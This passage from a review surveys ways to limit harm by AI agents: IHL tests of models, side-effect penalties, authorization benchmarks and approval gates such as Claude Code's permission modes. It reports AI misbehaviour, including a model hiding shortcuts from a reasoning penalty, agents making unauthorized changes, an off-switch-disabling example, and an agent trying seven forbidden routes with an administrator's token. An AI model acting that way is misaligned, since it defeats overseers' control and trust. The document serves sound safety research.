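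Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27%. Some models refused to answer certain scenarios, but their refusals had little to do with legal judgment. The three leading commercial models refused every scenario connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused a scenario from the former Soviet region, where the violence was similar.

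The scores warrant some caution because all three judge models were also tested, and two of them ranked first and second. Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mainly because they fail to recognize that a limit applies, since the models that mentioned more of the limits also complied more often. This is plausible, but more capable models would probably do better at both anyway. Recognizing a limit may also not be enough. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, extra signs that the target might be real made the model much more likely to acknowledge the possibility, but hardly less likely to go ahead.

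### Forbidden tactics that work

These tests gave the models a target to assess or a list of options to choose from. An agent that learns by trial and error can also find tactics that nobody listed. *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, Lieber Institute, 2025) describes how this could happen.

Their example is an agent that defends a military computer network. Its developers reward it for reducing the number of successful attacks and let it work out how. Such agents can already set up decoys, which are false systems that mislead an attacker. From past data, the agent might learn that attackers tend to leave Red Cross systems alone, or it might read online that the Red Cross has protected status. It could then disguise the military network as a Red Cross one. Against an enemy that obeys the law, the disguise would reduce attacks, so training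 would reward it.

This is the closest military counterpart to a software agent inventing a harmful subgoal. The commander asked for something legitimate, the agent adopted an intermediate aim nobody had reviewed, and the harm would fall on outsiders. If armies learned that a Red Cross label might hide a military network, real aid workers and their patients would lose some of their protection. The case is hypothetical, and Kwik and Wiese cite no agent that has done this.

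Under Article 38 of Additional Protocol I, any improper use of the emblem is a violation, even if it deceives nobody. Kwik and Wiese therefore think it makes no legal difference that the operators neither intended nor foresaw the disguise. But posing as an ordinary civilian network appears to be lawful if the purpose is purely defensive, and lawyers disagree about posing as the enemy.

Neither of the earlier designs would reliably catch this tactic. The ethical governor reviews only lethal actions, and falsely labeling a network is not lethal. The modular program would find no civilian deaths to weigh against the advantage. It would block the disguise only if someone had entered Article 38 as a treaty requirement and the program recognized the disguise as a use of the emblem.

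Kwik and Wiese suggest additional training, supervised by people, to teach the agent which domains, signs and network addresses it may not imitate. A list of prohibitions is more promising here than in the case of the false police tip, because misuse of the emblem is always wrong and developers can now foresee it. But it is hard to decide what counts as misuse online, because lawyers have not settled whether a network address or hidden data can be a protected sign. The Red Cross is testing a digital emblem with a security certificate, which would be very hard for an agent to fake.

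### Limits that commanders set in advance

Limits can be set before an agent starts work through training, but commanders could also set them through orders, as they already do for human crews. In *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues that rules of engagement suit military AI because they are specific and concrete yet flexible. He thinks they would be particularly useful for regulating how people and machines work together. For example, a rule might let a drone attack enemy radars in a marked area until dusk, and require an officer with engagement authority to approve anything else.

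Legal, military and technical experts met in The Hague in November 2024 to examine this idea. *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025), which came out of the meeting, identifies the unpredictability of AI as the central challenge. Rules of engagement also depend on the judgment of the people who follow them. Devitt (2023) points out in *Meaningful Human Command* that orders to machines would have to cover many more possibilities than orders to people, which leave room for interpretation.

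Devitt proposes a more detailed document, the advance control directive, for machines that will operate too fast for human supervision or out of contact. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment they want if they later become unable to choose. A commander would first study the machine in simulation. Engineers would slow the simulation of a cyber defense system so the commander could follow each decision, or speed up the simulation of a submarine drone that does almost nothing for weeks. The commander would then authorize the machine's behavior under stated conditions and accept responsibility for it.

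The directive would describe:

- the machine and its weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it can handle
- the missions it may carry out
- the legal rules that apply
- the commander's goals and tolerance for risk
- who is responsible for each function
- safety procedures
- how to recover a damaged machine
- the records it must keep for later review

Devitt argues that commanders can take moral responsibility only if they have all the relevant facts. A signature based on partial information would not be enough, just as a patient's consent is not valid if the doctor left out the main risk. This requirement is a useful safeguard against treating the directive as a formality.

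Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, largely because illnesses develop in ways that the earlier conversations did not cover. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions and that, unlike a patient, it will not change its mind. This is a good answer for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, but a poor one for a system that learns new tactics after the commander has signed the directive. None of the directive's nine items expressly covers what the machine should do in an unanticipated situation, although the safety procedures could include an order to stop.

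### Whether the law requires human judgment

Setting limits in advance is also central to the legal dispute over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after someone activates them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, argues that people must judge whether each attack is lawful in its context, and that commanders may leave technical tasks to machines but not this legal judgment. The ICRC points out that Article 57 addresses some of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC takes to mean people.

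The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit or when. The ICRC does not ask for a person to approve each strike as it happens, but the user must assess every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. This is possible only within tight limits. A warship remains a military target from hour to hour, but a house is a target only while soldiers are using it. People are even harder to assess, because a fighter may surrender or be wounded after the weapon is in the air.

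The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It thinks a weapon that keeps learning after activation would probably be already unlawful, because nobody could foresee what it would attack. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons to certain targets, areas and periods, and to places without civilians.

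*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* rejects parts of this view. It argues that the law regulates how armies use weapons and so provides no basis for a blanket ban. A weapon that sometimes mistakes a bulldozer for a tank may be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful beside a building site. The paper also argues that machines can already recognize uniforms and the usual signs of surrender, and that the law does not require an attacker to guess an enemy's hidden intentions. The argument is strongest for targets such as tanks and radars, against which the ICRC would also allow some use of these weapons, and weaker for wars in which fighters wear no uniform.

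*Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) is the most direct reply to the ICRC. Jensen argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, so an attack meets the legal standard if a machine can verify the target, minimize harm and weigh proportionality as well as a person can. He also points out that states disagree on the question, which makes it hard to claim that they have accepted a rule. He cites Masahiro Kurosaki's argument that the law centers on human decisions only because of its history.

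Jensen is probably right that existing law does not clearly settle the matter. The drafters of Article 57 had only people in mind because in the 1970s only people could plan an attack, so their wording is weak evidence for either side. But his argument permits only machines that can do the analysis, which he expects in the future. A score of 92% on written scenarios does not show that a model can do that analysis in a real war, particularly when the scenario may contain a mistake like the one in Minab.

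Keeping a named person responsible also has a practical benefit, whatever Article 57 requires. Faults in a machine, like the military faults Hathaway and Khan describe, are likely to recur if nobody has to answer for them.

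## Side-effect penalties

Arkin's ethical governor and the modular review by Kwik and colleagues both need someone to list what the law protects. In the late 2010s, reinforcement learning researchers looked for a way to prevent harm without such a list. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number its designers assign to its results. If the designers reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, it will walk through a vase in its way, because breaking the vase does not reduce its reward. Penalizing the robot separately for each breakable object would require another list. A side-effect penalty instead subtracts reward for any change to the world that the task did not require, so the designers do not have to name each change in advance.

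### The formula

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the general form. In slightly simplified notation, the agent's total reward for one step is

r(s, a) − β × d(n, b)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The state of the world before the agent acts |
| a | The action |
| r(s, a) | The reward for progress on the task |
| n | The new state, after the action |
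| b | The baseline, the state against which the penalty measures change |
| d(n, b) | The deviation, a number for how far the new state differs from the baseline |
| β | The weight, which sets how much reward each unit of change costs |

Suppose walking through the vase saves the robot time worth 2 points and changes the world by 0.5. The robot will go around if the penalty weight is above 4. Suppose another robot earns 50 points for making an omelette, and breaking the eggs also changes the world by 0.5. Any weight below 100 lets it cook. A weight of 10 therefore protects the vase and permits the omelette, although both breakages are irreversible. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette at any reward, which is one reason Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty.

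The formula separates required changes from unnecessary ones only by whether the reward outweighs the penalty, so a robot would still break the vase if it gained enough by doing so. This is a little like the proportionality rule, except that β fixes the weight of the penalty in advance and d measures all change, whether or not it hurts anyone.

### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues showed that two natural choices of baseline cause problems. They used grid-worlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. The example below combines two of theirs.

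A restaurant conveyor belt moves one square per turn. It carries a plate of sushi toward a hungry customer, who will eat it. Behind the sushi is a vase, which will fall off the end of the belt and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. For simplicity, let the deviation be the number of objects whose final state differs from the baseline.

| What the agent does | Result | Starting-state penalty | Inaction penalty | Stepwise inaction penalty |
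|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues the vase and leaves the sushi alone | Sushi eaten, vase whole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rescues the vase and takes the sushi too | Sushi uneaten, vase whole | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back | Sushi eaten, vase broken | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Nobody had eaten the sushi at that point, so the customer eating it counts as a change, and the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the plate away. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference. In a shared document, an agent with this baseline would have a reason to restore a paragraph that a colleague had deliberately deleted.

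The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never done anything. The agent is no longer penalized for the customer's meal, which would have happened anyway. But it is penalized for saving the vase, which would have broken. Once it has its reward, it does best to offset, or undo its own useful work, by putting the vase back on the belt.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent incurs one penalty for rescuing the vase and would incur another for any further change, such as putting the vase back or taking the sushi. It therefore does best to rescue the vase and stop.

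The original experiments mostly supported this reasoning. With the starting-state baseline, the two more sophisticated deviation measures made the agent take the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty made it put the vase back. The exceptions were mainly versions that ignored reversible changes, which did not penalize the rescue because the agent could undo it. With the stepwise baseline, every version avoided both faults.

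### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measured the deviation by comparing the states that the agent can still reach, rather than by counting the objects that have changed. A count would treat a crate the agent has moved across the floor like one it has wedged permanently into a corner.

Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get from x to y in any number of steps and 0 if it cannot. In a discounted version, R shrinks with the number of steps, so delays count as well. Relative reachability is then the average loss of reachability over all states:

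d(n, b) = (1 / number of states) × the sum, over every state y, of max(R(b; y) − R(n; y), 0)

The "max" means that a state adds to the penalty only if it has become harder to reach.

Suppose a crate can be in any of four places, one of which is a corner, and the agent's own position doesn't matter. The agent can push the crate from any open place to any other place, but it cannot move the crate out of the corner. Pushing the crate from one open place to another leaves all four states reachable, so the penalty is zero. Pushing it into the corner leaves only one reachable, so the deviation is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. If pushing the crate into the corner saves the agent 2 points, the penalty's weight has to be above about 2.7 to prevent it.

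A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. It failed in the crate experiment with every baseline. After pushing the crate in any direction, the agent is on the other side of it and cannot restore the exact original arrangement, so it receives the maximum penalty whether the push was harmful or harmless. For the same reason, it would receive the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

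Relative reachability does better, but when there are many objects, each one the agent breaks adds a smaller penalty than the last. In a room full of vases, each whole or broken, breaking one rules out half of all possible arrangements, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second rules out half of the rest, for a penalty of 0.25. The tenth adds only about 0.001, so an agent that has already done a lot of damage has little reason to stop. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to states that people value, which could reduce the problem, but someone would have to specify those states.

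### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which are separate from its task. For each goal i, let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect under that goal if it took action a now and pursued the goal as well as possible afterward. The method then uses three formulas:

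- penalty = the sum, over all auxiliary goals, of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|
- scale = the sum, over all auxiliary goals, of Q_i(s, nothing)
- total reward = r(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

Here λ is the weight, and dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units the designers use for the auxiliary goals.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching a door, but a crate blocks its path. It can push the crate into a corner or take two extra steps to push it aside. The numbers below are invented, except for the weight of 0.67, which Turner and colleagues used as their default.

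| Auxiliary goal | Q if it does nothing | Q if it pushes the crate into the corner | Q if it pushes the crate aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the crates | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Keep the floor clean | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reach the far wall | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Penalty | 0 | 8 + 0 + 1 = 9 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Penalty divided by the scale (20) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Cost at a weight of 0.67 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The corner route is worth 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If each extra step reduces the value of the final reward by 0.4%, the longer route is worth about 0.99 − 0.03 = 0.96, so the robot pushes the crate aside.

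The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in one test five were enough. They attribute this to the tendency of an agent's abilities to rise and fall together. A robot that breaks a machine becomes worse at nearly everything that involves the machine, so the damage will often reduce its ability to achieve a random goal.

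The robot was also penalized because the far wall became easier to reach. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because an agent that prevents people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In principle, a penalty on gains would also have discouraged Claude Mythos 5 from looking for an email account, a phone number and money, which are useful for many purposes. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a penalty also penalizes the agent for improvements that people would welcome.

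### Results in small and larger worlds

Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five grid-worlds, each with one possible side effect. "Yes" means the best available outcome.

| Design | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves its off-switch alone | Does not undo its own rescue | Does not block a moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
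| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains in reachability as well as losses. The baseline and the treatment of gains therefore seem to have mattered more in the comparison than whether the penalty was defined over states or goals.

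Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside tiny worlds. Attainable utility preservation needs only one learned estimate for each auxiliary goal, so it had a better chance of scaling. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Patterns of cells in the game grow, die and spread by fixed rules, and an agent can disturb them just by walking past. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers separately recorded how much it disturbed green patterns unrelated to the task. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration of the game.

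| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

These results are good for a method that had no information about the green cells, though they varied widely between tasks. A separate series of runs on the first task showed a smaller improvement, with just over half the side effects and 98% of the reward.

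A simpler penalty, which counted how many cells differed from the start of the game, often prevented more damage when the agent was the only source of change. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent usually wandered without earning any reward. This is the starting-state problem again, since the agent was penalized for changes it had not made.

More auxiliary goals had helped in the small worlds, but in SafeLife the agent did worse with four or eight than with one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. Side effects also tended to increase as they trained the agent on a wider range of levels. They had not tested the method in worlds where much of what matters is hidden from the agent, as is normal for an agent working on the internet.

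### Future tasks, and asking a person

Krakovna and other colleagues proposed a related method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). It adds a bonus, rather than subtracting a penalty, based on how well the agent could do various possible tasks after finishing its current one. A robot that may later have to put flowers in the vase has a reason not to break it now.

By itself, rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible brings interference back, because a future task might also need the sushi. The method therefore gives a bonus only for tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had followed some baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If the agent had done nothing, the customer would have eaten the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by keeping it. The vase would have broken, so the agent gets neither a bonus nor a penalty for keeping it whole,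 and it has no reason to put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this version avoids interference in worlds without chance events. Designers still have to choose the range of future tasks, and the method doesn't protect tasks they leave out.

The agent could also ask a person which side effects matter. Zhang, Durfee and Singh developed a method for this in 2018. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the designers represent the world as a set of features. The agent may change some of these freely and asks its supervisor about changing others. It chooses its questions by minimax regret, which keeps the worst possible shortfall as small as possible.

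Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 10 minutes by a permitted route, in 6 by crossing a rug, or in 5 by opening a door. It does not know whether it may touch the rug or the door, and it can ask about only one of them. It should ask about the door, because the most it can then lose is 4 minutes, compared with 5 if it asks about the rug. If the answer about the door is yes, it loses nothing. If the answer is no, it takes 10 minutes when the rug might have allowed 6. If it asks about the rug instead and the answer is no, it takes 10 minutes when the door might have allowed 5.

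This avoids treating every change as equally suspect, and it takes little of the supervisor's time. But it depends on someone describing the world with the right features. In the dinner example, an agent could ask whether it may exceed $400 or choose another restaurant, but it would not ask about a stranger's booking unless bookings were among its features.

Language-model agents can phrase a question about anything but may not notice when they should ask one. In the training experiment in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions learned to ask when a request could refer to more than one contact.

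### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt. The vase is still whole on the next turn, so the action seems harmless and the agent is not penalized. When the vase breaks two turns later, the agent is again not penalized, because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that turn.

Turner and colleagues worked out the same problem for an off-switch. People will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If each step of delay reduces a reward to 0.996 of its value, disabling the switch now is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250 under that goal. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch prevents the agent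 from being shut down.

The remedy is to predict several steps ahead. The agent imagines taking the action and then doing nothing for a while, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. It is still running in one future and off in the other, so the penalty is large. This worked in the grid-worlds, where the agents could look far enough ahead. An agent that looks nine steps ahead can still miss a harm that arrives on the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues devised a formula that adds up differences over all future steps, but gives less weight to later ones.

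### Harm in small steps

Dividing a harm into small steps does not automatically reduce the total penalty. Ten losses of 5 percentage points in an agent's ability to achieve some goal add up to the same unscaled penalty as one loss of 50. But if the designers ignore any action with a penalty below, say, 0.1, the agent can avoid the penalty by dividing the harm, because each of the ten steps has a penalty of only 0.05.

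The stepwise baseline also makes gradual damage harder for a supervisor to see. After each step, the damaged world becomes the new point of comparison, so no single comparison shows the total loss. A running total would help if someone checked it. With relative reachability, even that total can understate the damage, because the tenth broken vase adds almost nothing to it.

### Setting the weight

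A side-effect penalty has to be heavy enough to prevent harm without stopping the agent from doing its task. Turner and colleagues found that the agent in their grid-worlds never reached its goal when the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goals. This made the penalty 1 before weighting and the total reward 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. In SafeLife, the agent grew more cautious at a weight of 0.5 and stopped moving as the weight rose further.

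Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that performed best. They could do this because each test had a hidden score for safe behavior. A company deploying an agent has no such score for harms the company has not thought of. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large weight and reducing it until the agent does something useful. This is sensible for a robot that someone can watch, but it assumes that the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful.

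### Knowing what would have happened

Both inaction baselines require predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator, and the best design in the five-world comparison also planned with a perfect model. An agent on the internet has neither, and people are constantly changing the systems it works on.

Doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the driver did nothing. An agent that is compared with a passive driver therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. Following the road would be a better baseline, but designers would have to find a suitable baseline for each kind of task.

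An agent's mistakes can also distort the prediction. The models in the summer's hacking incidents often reasoned as if real systems were part of an exercise. If a model used the same reasoning to forecast side effects, it would predict no harm to real people and incur no penalty.

Attainable utility preservation is also weak at protecting strangers, because it measures the agent's abilities and not the victim's. Cancelling another customer's dinner reservation would hardly change what the agent can do later. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the auxiliary goals may not capture distant effects. Designers could add auxiliary goals that represent other people's interests, but they would need to know whom the agent might affect.

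### Penalties and language-model agents

These older penalties appear to have had little direct use in language-model agents. Nobody can list every possible state of an office's email system, and a language model does not come with reliable estimates of how well it could achieve thirty other goals. Recent work more often measures unwanted changes or blocks certain actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes POLAR, a 2026 system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Like some of the older methods, POLAR is based on reversibility, but it does not weigh a penalty against reward.

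*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does keep the trade-off. It adapts attainable utility preservation to work without estimates for auxiliary goals. A main model scores several possible actions for usefulness, and weaker overseer models score the same actions for qualities such as honesty and fairness. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness score minus the weighted penalty.

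The weight changes automatically after each action by η × (ℓ − α), where η is the step size, ℓ is the harm observed, and α is the rate of harm the user will accept. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 10%, one fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.09 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.01, so the weight holds steady on average when one action in ten is fully harmful. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, as long as the default is always safe and a heavy enough weight always leads to it.

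They tested the system on a text adventure game in which players face moral choices.

| Setting | Rate of avoidable violations | Average game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 |

A moderate penalty prevented many violations with no apparent loss of reward, while a strict one eliminated much of the reward. Performance fell more on a coding test in which the researchers sometimes instructed the agent to misbehave. The system met a 5% target but solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% without a penalty and 12.0% with the cautious default alone.

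The approach makes the weight much easier to set, but it is somewhat less general than the original method. Overseers looking for dishonesty or unfairness already have a list of what matters, and in the game the system had to recognize ethical violations beforehand because the cautious default was the action with the fewest of them. Because the penalty counts differences in both directions, an action that the overseers consider much better than the default also receives a larger penalty. Overman and Bayati concede that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. An agent could delete a company's customer records and still have a low average rate of harm if its other 99 actions were harmless.

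### Counting changes nobody authorized

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a test that doesn't require predicting an alternative world. It consists of 201 email, calendar and ticket-tracking tasks, each with a set of changes the user has authorized. A program replays what the agent did and subtracts the authorized changes, along with some routine bookkeeping. Any remaining change counts as "collateral damage" because it was unauthorized, whether or not it did harm. For example, if a user asks an agent to reply to a customer about an outage and the agent also comments on an internal ticket about it, the comment counts as collateral damage.

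Eleven models attempted every task, for a total of 2,211 runs. They made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two completed similar shares of the tasks. Tasks that involved linked records or several tools had about twice the rate of tasks where the target stood alone or the main risk was contact with outsiders.

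Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two fit the description. Models had instructions to ask in such cases but acted without asking 38.8% of the time. The test automatically counts an ambiguous task as successful, which inflates the 12.8% figure. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change, which is still a lot for an assistant handling hundreds of requests a week.

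Three people who had not designed the test reviewed a sample of the changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 of them, and that majority agreed with the program on 72. They reached no clear majority on some others, so even in office work, people disagree about what a request implies. The test also works only because someone wrote out the authorized changes for each task, which is the labor that side-effect penalties were meant to save.

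Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the older grid-worlds as text for language models. In the crate puzzle, where the maximum score is about 45, all four models they tested scored 6 to 10 points lower on the hidden measure, which includes safety, than on the visible reward. The models had no description of the goal or of what counted as safe. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward in some of these worlds, the gap between the two scores widened. Training on the visible reward alone evidently does not teach a model to respect a value that the reward omits.

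### Google's misplaced penalty

Developers use penalties when they train language models, often against reward hacking, but a penalty can suppress the evidence of a behavior more than the behavior itself. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described this happening at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

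Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The accident occurred in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Openly discussed shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, but features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less.

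This penalty applied to what a model wrote, not to changes in the world, so it is only indirect evidence about side-effect penalties. Side-effect penalties could fail in a similar way, though, because developers can penalize only the changes they detect. If training penalizes an agent for altering a company's main database but not for altering an unmonitored copy, the agent may learn to alter the copy. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning, since investigators may need that reasoning to find out what a model did.

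## Approval gates

An approval gate makes some of an agent's actions wait until a person or another program allows them. Unlike a side-effect penalty, it does not change which actions the agent chooses. An aircraft crew that needs clearance to attack an unplanned target faces a similar gate. Gates are much more common than penalties in today's agents, partly because developers can add one without retraining the model or predicting what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

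### The parts of a gate

A gate needs a trigger that determines which actions must wait for approval. The trigger might depend on the tool (any outgoing email), the location (any file outside the project folder), an estimate of the risk, or the agent's own uncertainty. All other actions fall within the agent's delegation envelope, the set of actions it may take without asking.

The reviewer needs enough information to judge the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. A request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the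 agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

An approval decision can come from a fixed rule, another model, the user or someone with more authority. If the answer takes time, the agent has to be able to wait. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes software that escalates a decision by saving the agent's state, registering the request as pending, notifying whoever has the authority to answer, and resuming from the saved point when the answer arrives. After a long wait, the agent should probably check the facts again, since a branch that was unused in the morning may hold a colleague's work by the afternoon.

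The program also needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, tries to delete something as important as the user's home folder in one of its more autonomous modes, a request appears in the terminal with a two-minute countdown. According to Anthropic's documentation, if nobody responds, the program refuses the deletion and the agent carries on with other work.

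Tallam argues that a gate should offer more options than yes or no. A reviewer could narrow the agent's permissions, change the action, postpone it until some condition holds, or have the program undo earlier steps. For example, the reviewer might let the dinner agent contact the restaurant, but only in the woman's own name.

An agent that is refused an action still has the same goal and may look for another way to reach it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, one agent tried seven times to clear calendar data by a forbidden route. It used every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate blocked it, and the agent openly described the attempts in its final message, but it had evidently treated the refusal as a technical obstacle. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software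 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend letting users reject an entire approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent forbidden to delete a file with one command can reasonably infer that it should try another.

### Approving plans, actions and classes of action

The reviewer can approve a whole plan before work begins. This takes one decision and shows how the steps fit together. But at that point the agent has not yet run into any obstacles. A reviewer who approves "check the favorite restaurant, then book a table for eight" has not considered what the agent should do if the restaurant is full. The approval could also seem to cover whatever the agent later does to carry out the plan.

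Approving each action covers steps that nobody planned but causes many more interruptions. Approving a class of actions reduces the interruptions. The woman could allow all searches, forbid all cancellations and ask to see every payment. However, software usually recognizes a class by the form of a command, while the harm often depends on its content. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write in instruction files for Claude Code with the controls the program can enforce. A rule such as "never commit secrets" has no equivalent control, because no permission pattern inspects what a file contains. An automated count suggested that the built-in controls could cover 16.6% of the written rules, and human checks showed that this figure was too high.

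Classes of approved actions also tend to grow. A user who clicks "always allow" to stop one annoying request may permit far more actions than they intended. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff who used its coding agent had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

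The agent can also start the review itself. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish this escalation from a checkpoint, where the agent always stops at a fixed step. A checkpoint suits a step that designers know will matter, such as submitting a final document after the agent has freely edited drafts. Escalation suits problems that nobody could tie to a particular step in advance, so it is the natural response to a new subgoal. But it works only if the agent asks, which models in the office-task test often failed to do. Claude Code's auto mode encourages the model to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, although the model still asks when the user's request explicitly calls for it.

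### How Claude Code checks an action

Claude Code lets users choose how much it may do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes.

| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that an automated reviewer approves |
| Auto | Everything that passes background safety checks |
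| Don't ask | Only tools approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Auto mode replaces most human approvals with a classifier, a separate model that decides whether each action may run. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default for many users in August. By late November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. An action goes through the checks in this order:

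1. The program looks for a rule that the user or organization has written. A matching rule allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. In auto mode, the program ignores very broad permissions, such as one for all Python commands.
2. If no rule settles the matter, the program allows actions that only read information and edits to files in the project folder. It makes exceptions for sensitive files, including the agent's own settings.
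3. The classifier judges almost everything else, such as shell commands and requests to outside services.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

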